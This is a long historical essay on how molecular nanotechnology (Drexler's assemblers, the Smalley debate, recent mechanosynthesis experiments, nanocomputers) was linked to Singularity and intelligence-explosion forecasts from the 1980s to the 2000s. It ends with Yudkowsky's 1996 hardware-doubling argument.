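# Nanotechnology as a catastrophic and transformative risk in early Singularity thinking

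## Molecular nanotechnology, the Singularity and the people who linked them

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building objects with molecule-sized machines, which would put molecules in chosen places, one or a few at a time. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea in the 1980s, but nobody has yet built such machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people could no longer foresee what would happen.

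Molecular nanotechnology and the Singularity have separate origins as ideas, but from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s many of the same people believed in both and expected both within a few decades. They thought molecular machines would give AI researchers enormously powerful computers, and artificial intelligence would do the design work that molecular machines required. They hoped for an end to poverty, disease and ageing. They also thought that either technology might destroy civilization first, and some of them feared nanotechnology more than AI.

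### Assemblers, replicators and nanocomputers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to the silicon chip, handles atoms in large groups. A transistor of the mid-1980s held trillions of atoms, and engineers did not position them individually. Molecular technology would handle atoms one by one. Drexler had a working precedent in the ribosome, the structure in living cells that joins amino acids into a protein in the order specified by a strand of RNA. A ribosome is a programmable machine that builds complex molecules, though it can build only proteins.

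An assembler is a hypothetical machine that would build with many kinds of reactive molecule, as the ribosome builds with amino acids. In ordinary chemistry, molecules tumble about in a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. An assembler would instead hold a molecule at the tip of an arm and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. This is called mechanosynthesis. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote Drexler's description of what a visitor would see in a simulation where atoms are the size of marbles. The arm ends in a knob like a fist, with a few atoms for knuckles. It presses two of these atoms into a hollow in a block on a conveyor belt, where they quiver and then snap across to the block.

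Drexler introduced these machines under the heading "Universal Assemblers", and the phrase caught on, but it overstates his claim. As Freitas and Merkle point out, he plainly denies in the same book that assemblers could build everything that could exist.

Drexler estimated how long a replicator, a machine that can copy itself, would take to do so if it were built around assemblers, by counting its atoms. An assembler would have about a million atoms. Adding more arms, an instruction tape, a tape reader, some chemical processors and a simple computer would bring the total to under 150 million, which Drexler raised to a billion for safety. At a million atoms a second, the system would copy itself in a thousand seconds, about as fast as a bacterium divides. The estimate depends mostly on the speed of the arm. Drexler defended that speed by noting that fast enzymes process almost a million molecules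 a second and that, by a scaling rule, an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often.

A single machine copying itself would make thirty-six copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double thirty-six times in that period, to more than 68 billion (2<sup>36</sup>). Freitas and Merkle describe a later design of Drexler's in which the machine is a tube about 200 nanometres wide and 650 long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), with two arms and its own computer. The daughter machine slowly emerges from one end of the tube.

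Assemblers would matter to the economy only if they could double their numbers by copying themselves, since one machine adding atoms to a workpiece would take far too long to make anything a person could use. Drexler imagined a vat of replicators that, once reprogrammed to build instead of copy, would grow a rocket engine of diamond fibre and sapphire in less than a day. Those replicators would depend on chemicals supplied by people. The fear of "gray goo", runaway machines that consume the biosphere, comes from the idea of an autonomous replicator that could feed itself in the open environment.

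A nanocomputer is a computer with molecule-sized parts. Drexler's example was mechanical, with sliding rods instead of wires, because its behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electrons in tiny circuits. With a billion bytes of storage, it would fit in a box a micron wide, roughly the size of a bacterium. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times more slowly than electrical ones, but they would travel only a millionth of the distance, so the delay would be about a tenth as long. Drexler expected the mechanical version to be faster than the electronic computers of the 1980s, and electronic nanocomputers to be thousands of times faster than that decade's microcomputers.

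### From Feynman's talk to Nanosystems

Histories of this subject usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959, published in February 1960 as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. Feynman asked how small people could write and build if the known laws of physics were the only limit. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, shrunk 25,000 times, would fit on the head of a pin, with each printed dot still 32 atoms across. To build at small scales, he suggested remote-controlled hands a quarter of normal size, which would make ten sets a quarter of their own size, and so on until a billion tiny lathes were at work, together using less than 2 percent of the material in one full-size lathe. Finally, he asked whether people might "arrange the atoms one by one", and saw nothing in physics against it within the limits of chemical stability.

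Feynman wanted small parts largely for computers. With the components of 1959, a machine with enough elements to recognize a face or choose its own method of calculation would be the size of the Pentagon, and it would be slow because signals need time to cross it. The idea that miniaturization might lead to machine judgement was therefore already in his talk, but self-replication was not. *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program* (Smith 1998) credits Feynman with tiny factories that make copies of themselves. In the transcript, however, larger tools make smaller ones, and the factories are identical to one another but do not copy themselves.

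Drexler started from biology, arguing in a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that engineers could learn to design proteins and use them as machine parts. In *Engines of Creation*, a popular book with a foreword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, he proposed that protein machines would build tougher machines of ceramic or diamond, which would be the assemblers. He expected the results to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years". *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, contains the technical case that critics of feasibility have to answer, with calculations for bearings, gears, computers and manufacturing systems.

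The word "nanotechnology" acquired a second meaning. (Drexler did not coin it, although the hackers' glossary known as the Jargon File says he did; the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used it in 1974 for very precise machining.) The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, used it for "thorough control of the structure of matter at the molecular level". Smith noted that others meant only a continuation of existing miniaturization: denser chips, harder materials, and improved coatings and catalysts. He put worldwide spending on nanotechnology research at more than a billion dollars a year, at a time when the United States had no formal policy for it. The US government announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. The money went mainly to research of the second kind, on materials, electronics, instruments and medicine, and the initiative was not a programme to build assemblers.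 Early Singularity writers who warned about nanotechnology meant Drexler's machines, so the growth of the funded field is poor evidence for or against their claims about those machines.

### From the intelligence explosion to the Singularity

The other idea also goes back to the 1950s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime colleague of Turing, took the next step, and the timeline dates his first version of it to 1959, the year of Feynman's talk.

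Good gave the full argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument relies on an unstated premise that machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. The paper begins by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Thirty-five years later, people who wanted AI as protection against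 nanotechnology had the same idea.

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, had used the word "singularity" for this prospect since the 1980s. The text that spread it was an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, better known under the title "The Coming Technological Singularity". It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
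- a large computer network that wakes up, together with its users;
- a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on hardware's steady progress. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, writing that an arrival before 2005 or after 2030 would surprise him. He also wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the machines of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and the Singularity might never come.

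Molecular machinery is not among Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. He admired Drexler's work and repeated its grim remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. But for Vinge superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He reasoned that human minds set the pace of invention. However good their tools, people would still have to do the designing, and hardware would eventually stop improving because no one could automate the next round of design. Vinge thought such a world would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress. The pace would change only when something cleverer than people took over the inventing, and people could then no longer foresee the result. On this view, an assembler could help bring about the Singularity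 by making better computers possible, but its invention would not itself be the Singularity.

Many people used the word more loosely. Vinge traced it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" and seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. In the 1990s it often meant any short period in which technology would transform human life faster than people could follow, a description that fitted the arrival of assemblers as well as it did AI. This looser usage obscures a disagreement about how important assemblers are. People who think assemblers alone would overturn the world have reason to worry about them first, while those who agree with Vinge will see them as a stage, which might well be lethal, on the way to a larger change.

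### Where the two ideas met

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology. Its conferences were among the few places where laboratory chemists met people who wanted to talk about the year 2030. Smith describes a $250,000 prize that the institute offered in 1996 for a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device.

The Extropians were a Californian movement that favoured life extension, free markets and human enhancement. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Morrow started it around a magazine in 1988. The movement's mailing list, opened in 1991, became the main place for arguing about nanotechnology and AI together. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a self-taught teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky, all posted there. Yudkowsky later set up a second list, SL4, for people who found the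 Extropians not radical enough. The name means "shock level four", from Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly, on which nanotechnology ranked lower, at level three.

Two organizations tried to build these technologies. The software entrepreneur James Von Ehr founded Zyvex in Texas in 1997 to build an assembler, and hired Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who had become one of the leading theorists of molecular machines. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It planned to write a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself until it surpasses humans.

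These circles overlapped heavily, and their members had read the same few books. So when a dozen of them agreed that assemblers were likely by 2020, their agreement was much weaker evidence than a dozen independent opinions would have been.

### Main texts, 1986 to 2008

- **1986:** Drexler, *Engines of Creation*. The popular case for assemblers, with a chapter on thinking machines.
- **1992:** Drexler, *Nanosystems*. The technical case.
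- **1993:** Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity".
- **1996:** Yudkowsky, "Staring into the Singularity". An enthusiast's essay, first of several versions.
- **2000:** Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". A leading computer scientist's call in *Wired* to give up dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.
- **2000:** Robert Freitas, "Some Limits to Global Ecophagy". The first detailed calculation of how fast gray goo could spread.
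- **2001:** Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*.
- **2002:** Bostrom, "Existential Risks". A ranking of threats to human survival, with the misuse of nanotechnology near the top.
- **2003:** Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, an exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* on whether assemblers are possible.
- **2004:** Chris Phoenix and Drexler, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". An argument that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators.
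- **2005:** Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **2008:** Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (editors), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Separate chapters on AI, by Yudkowsky, and on nanotechnology, by Phoenix and Mike Treder.

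## Whether assemblers can be built

Nearly every hope and fear about nanotechnology in the early Singularity literature depends on assemblers being possible. Writers of the period often failed to separate three questions: whether an assembler is physically possible, whether anyone knows a series of steps that would lead to one, and whether those steps would take years or a century. Smith reported that proponents in the 1990s, including several Nobel laureates, thought the work needed no new scientific breakthroughs, only more skill with single molecules and better computing. That claim is about the steps to an assembler, but most of the published argument for assemblers is about whether they are physically possible.

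### Drexler's case

Drexler's argument for assemblers begins with the living cell, and his main precedent is the ribosome. Early critics thought that heat or quantum uncertainty would make any molecular machine useless. Freitas and Merkle replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that cells are full of molecular machines that work despite both. But the ribosome builds only proteins, so it is weak evidence that a machine could build stiff solids such as diamond, and Drexler needed a separate argument for those.

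The argument for assemblers is that they could control where molecules react. Chemists who mix molecules in a flask get the product they want by choosing ones that react much more readily at one place than elsewhere. An assembler's arm would choose the place itself, so it could use even a molecule that reacts with almost anything, because that molecule would touch only its target. The arm would also speed up the reaction by holding the two molecules in the best alignment while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduced for *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler claimed that suitably chosen molecules would react in this way about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches.

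The arm has to hit the right spot, and heat makes everything shake. A critic named Moskovits objected that a tiny robot's limbs would jitter too much for accurate work. In its reply, *Nanotechnology Debate: Round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits*, the Foresight Institute referred him to the chapters of *Nanosystems* on the subject. The calculation there starts from a textbook result. The tip of an arm wanders around its target by a typical distance σ:

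σ = √(k<sub>B</sub>T / k<sub>s</sub>)

Here k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and k<sub>s</sub> is the stiffness of the arm, the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

The tip's wandering follows a bell curve. If a miss of 0.1 nanometres in one direction would spoil the reaction, this tip would miss about once in a million attempts, and a tip on an arm twice as stiff would miss about four times in a trillion. A machine of a billion atoms, placed one at a time, would contain about a thousand misplaced atoms if built with the softer arm, but would almost always be perfect if built with the stiffer one. Because errors fall so steeply as stiffness increases, Drexler wanted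 short, thick arms of diamond and regarded proteins, which are floppy, as only an early stage.

The calculation is sound within its limits, and Drexler's best-known opponent, Richard Smalley, accepted much of it. Smalley was a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Bishop (1997), in *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, a mailing-list post, quotes Smalley's view that above one nanometre Drexler's robot assembler "almost certainly will work". Smalley's doubts concerned the last nanometre. The formula gives the position of the tip, but it cannot predict what the molecules will do once they touch.

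### Fat fingers, sticky fingers

Smalley presented his doubts to a wide audience in September 2001 in a *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. He argued that the electrons that hold atoms together respond to every atom nearby, and that an ordinary reaction involves between five and fifteen atoms. To control the reaction, a robot would need an arm for each atom. The arms must themselves be made of atoms, so they would not fit in the reaction site, which is only about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would cling to the hand that carried it, so the robot often could not release it in the right place. Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible. Hal Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, posted long excerpts to a mailing list and remarked that readers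 who knew Smalley's criticisms would find nothing new.

Drexler answered in an open letter, the first of four in the 2003 exchange. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His machines would hold reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without such fingers.

Smalley took the mention of enzymes as a concession. He replied that enzymes work in water, and that a machine that works in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials of modern technology. He asked what liquid would replace water if Drexler's machine did without it, and where this new chemistry was. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without living things, sometimes by depositing hot vapours on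 a surface, and a machine would add control over position. In KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), Drexler also answered that many enzymes do work outside water, as the chemist Alexander Klibanov had been showing since 1984.

In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will certainly make something happen, but usually the wrong thing. Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, engineers would choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that there was more than "a very, very short list" of workable choices. He ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children. Before a talk at local schools, he had read essays by thirty pupils, and nearly half of them thought self-replicating nanobots were possible.

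The fat-fingers objection fails against Drexler's actual design. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that many reactions need only two partners, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. The chemists Ho and Lee had already joined molecules this way with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that scans a surface with an extremely sharp needle. If the space around the tip proved too tight, ordinary chemistry could supply blocks of 10 to 100 atoms for the machine to join.

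Smalley was also attacking an older design than the one Drexler was defending. He criticized the idea of a tiny robot that carries its own chemistry and copies itself, whereas *Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory with conveyors and fixed arms. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) called tiny self-replicating machines needlessly complex and inefficient. But Drexler's 1986 book had described replicating assemblers at length, and most readers knew that book and not *Nanosystems*.

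The sticky-fingers objection is harder to dismiss. A tool that carries a molecule to a surface is bonded to it, and when the tool pulls back, one of several bonds has to break. If the wrong one breaks, the molecule stays on the tool, or the tool tears a piece out of the surface. Freitas and Merkle answered that a great many reactions could still work even if some do not, and that the ribosome releases the molecules it builds. This is true, but designers would still have to find the workable reactions one by one, and Smalley's remark about a short list amounts to the same point.

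Philip Moriarty, a sympathetic experimental physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms on surfaces, reached much the same view. He called the core of Drexler's scheme "inspiring yet demonstrably valid". But in *Nanotechnology: Radical New Science or Plus ça Change?* (2005), his introduction to a public debate at the university, he wrote that *Nanosystems* left out the detailed chemistry for each material, which he compared to a computer's machine language. He expected such chemistry to work for a narrow range of materials, and thought the claim that assemblers could make virtually anything was fundamentally flawed. Surface scientists in the audience asked about friction, contamination and the accuracy of the simulations. Richard Jones, another physicist, argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably resemble the soft, wet machinery of cells rather than miniature gears.

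In most of the scenarios that worried Singularity writers, an assembler would only need to make its own parts and some useful or dangerous products. A short list of reactions might be enough if those reactions could make every part of the machine, including the tips of its tools. Smalley gave no reason to think such a list was impossible, but Drexler did not produce one that anyone had tested.

### The 2006 review

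Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published something close to one. A 2003 law had required the council to examine the feasibility of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules come together by themselves, as they do when ice crystals form. Its committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and decided to consider complex manufacturing systems as well. The results appear in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the council's review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

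The committee found that self-assembly already works for materials and simple devices. But self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal one grows with the number of parts, and almost no complicated products would come out right. Restricting how the parts move would reduce mistakes, which is a point in favour of Drexler's approach.

The committee was cautious about Drexler's own proposals. It wrote that his arguments used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build. Showing that a structure would be stable does not explain how to make it, and the tools for making it did not exist. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, or the best line of research towards them. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. It reported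 no mistake in Drexler's physics, but it did not endorse his numbers.

Drexler welcomed the review as a return to realism. He wrote that the committee had found that error rates, speeds and the like could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence. The committee had actually used those words about the perfection and complexity of the eventual products. It was less encouraging about error rates and speeds, which it said "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

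### Experiments with single atoms and bonds

Experimenters had been moving single atoms since 1989, when IBM scientists spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel crystal. *It's a Smaller World*, a Project Syndicate article sceptical of assemblers, describes the experiment. Xenon barely sticks to anything, so such patterns last only at very low temperatures. But an assembler has to make and break covalent bonds, the strong bonds that hold diamond and silicon together.

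Progress with those bonds was slower. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and removed chosen hydrogen atoms with an electric current from a microscope tip. The patterns survived at room temperature. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. The National Research Council's committee also described Australian work that used Lyding's method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. Most of these experiments broke bonds with electric current or voltage, whereas mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense should need only a push or a pull.

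Moriarty noted in 2005 that nobody had yet performed the most basic operation in *Nanosystems*, mechanically pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface, and that no experimental programme existed to develop such operations. CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, now has one. In December 2025 the company reported mechanically removing hydrogen from silicon. In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) described placing carbon atoms on silicon in pairs. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) described both adding carbon and removing silicon.

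Their method turns the usual microscope upside down. Instead of moving a sharp needle over a flat surface, they move a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with tall molecules, each of which serves as a needle and as a tool. The tool molecule is a tiny cage, shaped like a fragment of diamond, that stands on three legs. It carries two carbon atoms at the top under a protective cap of iodine. To place the carbon, the researchers:

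1. remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip at the chosen spot;
2. knock the iodine off the tool with a higher voltage, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive;
3. line up the tool with the spot and set the voltage to zero;
4. push the chip towards the tool and draw it back, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until the carbon stays on the chip.

The bond forms and breaks by mechanical force alone, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. This is recognizably the operation Drexler described in the 1980s.

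| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pair left on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Carbon pair on a prepared spot in hydrogen-covered silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| One pair extended to a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
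| Other pair extended in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Silicon atom removed with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

These figures bear directly on the 2003 dispute. On bare silicon, the researchers could aim the tool to within a fraction of an atom's width, but nearly half the time they did not get the intended reaction. Often the carbon stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface, which is the sticky-fingers problem almost exactly as Smalley described it. Carbon's bonds to the tool and to the surface are nearly equal in strength, so small differences determine the outcome.

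The researchers then changed the conditions, as Drexler had said engineers would. To remove silicon, Blue and colleagues replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, including 100 times at 77 degrees above absolute zero. Cowie and colleagues succeeded in adding carbon by keeping the old tool and covering the surface with hydrogen everywhere except at the chosen spot. So Smalley was right that position alone does not determine the outcome of a reaction, but wrong to treat this as an insurmountable problem. It is still unknown how many reactions can be controlled this way, because the two papers cover only a handful on one material.

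All the researchers have worked for a company that wants to sell this technology, and the company keeps the underlying data private. They identify the structures mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations. The images, the outcomes of repeated trials and the calculated reaction paths agree well, but confirmation by an independent laboratory would strengthen the case.

### How far this is from an assembler

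The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues report is an X of 18 atoms. Drexler estimated in 2006 that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in hours or less. Ten kilograms of diamond contains about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> atoms.

The operations are also far from reliable enough. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, a sequence of a hundred steps will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Even 163 successes out of 163 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent. A machine of a billion atoms needs a failure rate of about one in a billion, or a way to repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues took a first step toward repair by picking up stray silicon atoms that an operation had left behind. Speed is another obstacle. In the carbon work, the researchers take a new image of the surface after every small push, so a single placement takes many scans,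 while Drexler's arms would perform a million operations a second. Automation may help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that manipulates single molecules.

By the formula for thermal wandering, a tip at 4 degrees above absolute zero shakes about one-ninth as much as it would at room temperature. The experiments therefore do not yet test Drexler's claim that stiff arms would be accurate enough at room temperature.

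The apparatus falls short of an assembler mainly because it cannot make any part of itself. Chemists synthesize the tool molecules in flasks, and each can deliver its carbon pair only once. An assembler would have to reload its tools and eventually build new ones, along with arms, bearings and a computer. Nobody has built a working machine part by mechanosynthesis.

Drexler proposed a different way to reach that point. In the 2003 letters, he suggested starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, perhaps with help from microscope tips, and making simple machines out of them. Those machines would give engineers some control over position, which they would use to build better machines, repeating the process until they could build the factory. By 2006 he had a more definite version, in which folded DNA would supply a framework of a million atoms, and engineered proteins would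 attach at chosen places on it and hold stronger, stiffer parts. For a technology roadmap, the Foresight Institute (2007) collected papers on these methods and on microscope-based diamond building, growing crystals layer by layer, and ordinary synthetic chemistry. The number of candidates showed that nobody knew which of them would work.

The biological part of that plan has advanced furthest. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) reports that researchers can now make artificial molecular machines, DNA folded into programmed shapes and proteins designed with AI, but still describes the molecular factory as a long-term goal. Researchers have not yet gone from soft structures in water to stiff machines that build other stiff machines.

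Supporters and reviewers both compared assemblers to spaceflight, but at different stages of its development. Freitas and Merkle likened the absence of assemblers to the absence of moon rockets in 1950, when large rockets had already flown and the remaining work was mostly engineering. The National Research Council's committee pointed to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper, which worked out the theory of space travel by rocket more than half a century before the first satellite reached orbit. Both comparisons imply that assemblers are possible, but the comparison to 1903 fits the record better.

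Freitas and Merkle also suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They took the 45 years between the first hand-operated replicating toy and the first automatic one, and added them to the date of the first hand-assembled microbe. They thought the schedule depended much more on money than on technical difficulty. Their argument that assemblers are physically possible has held up well, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 have strengthened it. The forecast date had little to do with that argument, and by 2026 their own laboratory had got only as far as placing carbon atoms two at a time.

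## How nanocomputers were expected to produce AI

Singularity writers of the 1990s thought assemblers would speed up AI mainly by making computers. Assemblers that could copy themselves could also build enormous numbers of processors, and a researcher would soon have more computing power on a desk than a human brain has. Many of these writers expected AI to follow almost automatically.

*Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) gave a short version of the argument. Once assemblers had multiplied, they could add computing capacity almost instantly, even by building computers without molecular parts. Assemblers might also make gene probes, or implants that connect brains to computers, but Clemmensen thought that if assemblers brought on the Singularity, the added computing power would do it first. He later lost the paper, and the writer Damien Broderick reposted it to the SL4 list in January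 2002.

Clemmensen thought a more likely route was people and computers working together over the Internet, which he expected to succeed sooner and on hardware that probably already existed. They would still need new programs, and "the software is the hard part". The nanotechnology route has the same difficulty, because building a processor with an assembler does not provide the software to run on it.

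### Drexler's rod-logic computer

Drexler's mechanical computer uses "rod logic". Rods about a nanometre wide, with knobs along their sides, slide in channels and cross at right angles. A rod's knob blocks the crossing rod in one position and leaves it free to move in another. Whether a rod can move therefore depends on the positions of others, which is enough to make a logic gate. Engineers can build any logical function from one simple kind of gate, and a rod-logic gate would occupy about 16 cubic nanometres.

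In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) describes Drexler's standard nanocomputer design as a cube 400 nanometres on a side, with a million gates and 10,000 registers, the cells that hold the numbers in use. It would use 60 billionths of a watt and perform about a billion operations a second, about ten times as many as a typical desktop computer in 1998. A hundred million of these machines would fit in a cube a fifth of a millimetre across.

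A physical argument supports the power figure, implausible as it looks. Thermodynamics requires that erasing a bit of information dissipate at least about 0.7 k<sub>B</sub>T of energy, but it sets no minimum for moving a rod out and back. A computer that returns its rods to their starting positions without erasing anything can recover most of the energy that moved them. Freitas puts the loss at about 0.003 k<sub>B</sub>T per gate per cycle, and it falls towards zero as the rods move more slowly.

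Heat would still be a problem in large machines. Packed solidly, these computers would give off about a megawatt per cubic centimetre. Drexler's design removes the heat with a coolant that runs through branching channels at nearly the speed of sound, but a large machine would probably have to spread its processors out. Freitas estimated that electronic nanocomputers could switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster than mechanical ones, so Drexler's speed figures were cautious, provided that someone could build the machine.

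### How many would match a brain

To compare these machines with a brain, people needed a figure for the brain's processing power. Nobody could measure it, so they estimated it in several ways.

The simplest way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10<sup>15</sup> synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed fewer synapses but faster ones, counted each signal as five bits, and got about 10<sup>17</sup>.

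In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because programmers already knew how to reproduce part of what the retina does. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching all of it would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

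Merkle also estimated the brain's computing power from its energy use. He assumed that the brain spends about 10 watts on useful computation, and calculated that an impulse uses 5 × 10<sup>-15</sup> joules to travel a millimetre. All the brain's impulses together can then travel at most 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> millimetres a second. Merkle guessed that an impulse meets about one synapse per millimetre, so the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> synapse operations a second. His final range was 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

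| Brain estimate | Operations a second | Rod-logic computers needed | Power they would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, low | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10,000 | 0.6 milliwatts |
| Moravec | 10<sup>14</sup> | 100,000 | 6 milliwatts |
| Merkle, high | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10 million | 0.6 watts |
| Bostrom, high | 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 million | 6 watts |

The highest estimate of the brain's computing power is 10,000 times the lowest, but a nanocomputer matching even the highest would use less power than the brain's 25 watts. People who expected nanocomputers could therefore ignore the disagreement, whereas for those extrapolating from ordinary chips, it changed the forecast by up to twenty years.

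Merkle went further, and predicted that a desktop computer made by mature nanotechnology would do the work of a billion to a trillion people. He seems to have divided its 10<sup>25</sup> gate operations a second by his two figures for the brain. But a single instruction takes many gate operations. Drexler's processor uses a million gates to carry out one instruction per cycle, so Merkle's desktop would perform about 10<sup>19</sup> instructions a second. If imitating one synapse operation takes one instruction, that is the equivalent of a thousand to a million people. This is a millionth of Merkle's estimate, but it is still enough for the argument to hold.

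### Three years to infinity

Yudkowsky had an argument in which computers, once they could think, would design their own successors faster and faster. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians' list on 18 November 1996. Ten days later the list carried *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, his letter to someone whom *Fortune* had quoted in praise of nanotechnology. It reduces the argument to six lines. The brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and current computers 10<sup>12</sup>. Computers double in power every eighteen months, and Yudkowsky took this to mean eighteen months of the researchers' own experience. When the researchers are themselves computers, each doubling in speed halves the time to the next one. The waits add up to a finite total:

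18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

| Step | Result | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Divide 10<sup>17</sup> by 10<sup>12</sup> | Computers must become 100,000 times faster | The brain estimate is right, and a top supercomputer is the right starting point |
| Allow 18 months per doubling | About 17 doublings in 25 years, ending in late 2021 | Chips keep improving at the same pace |
| Hand the research to computers | The next doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on | Programs as good as human researchers are ready when the hardware is, and only thinking time limits progress |
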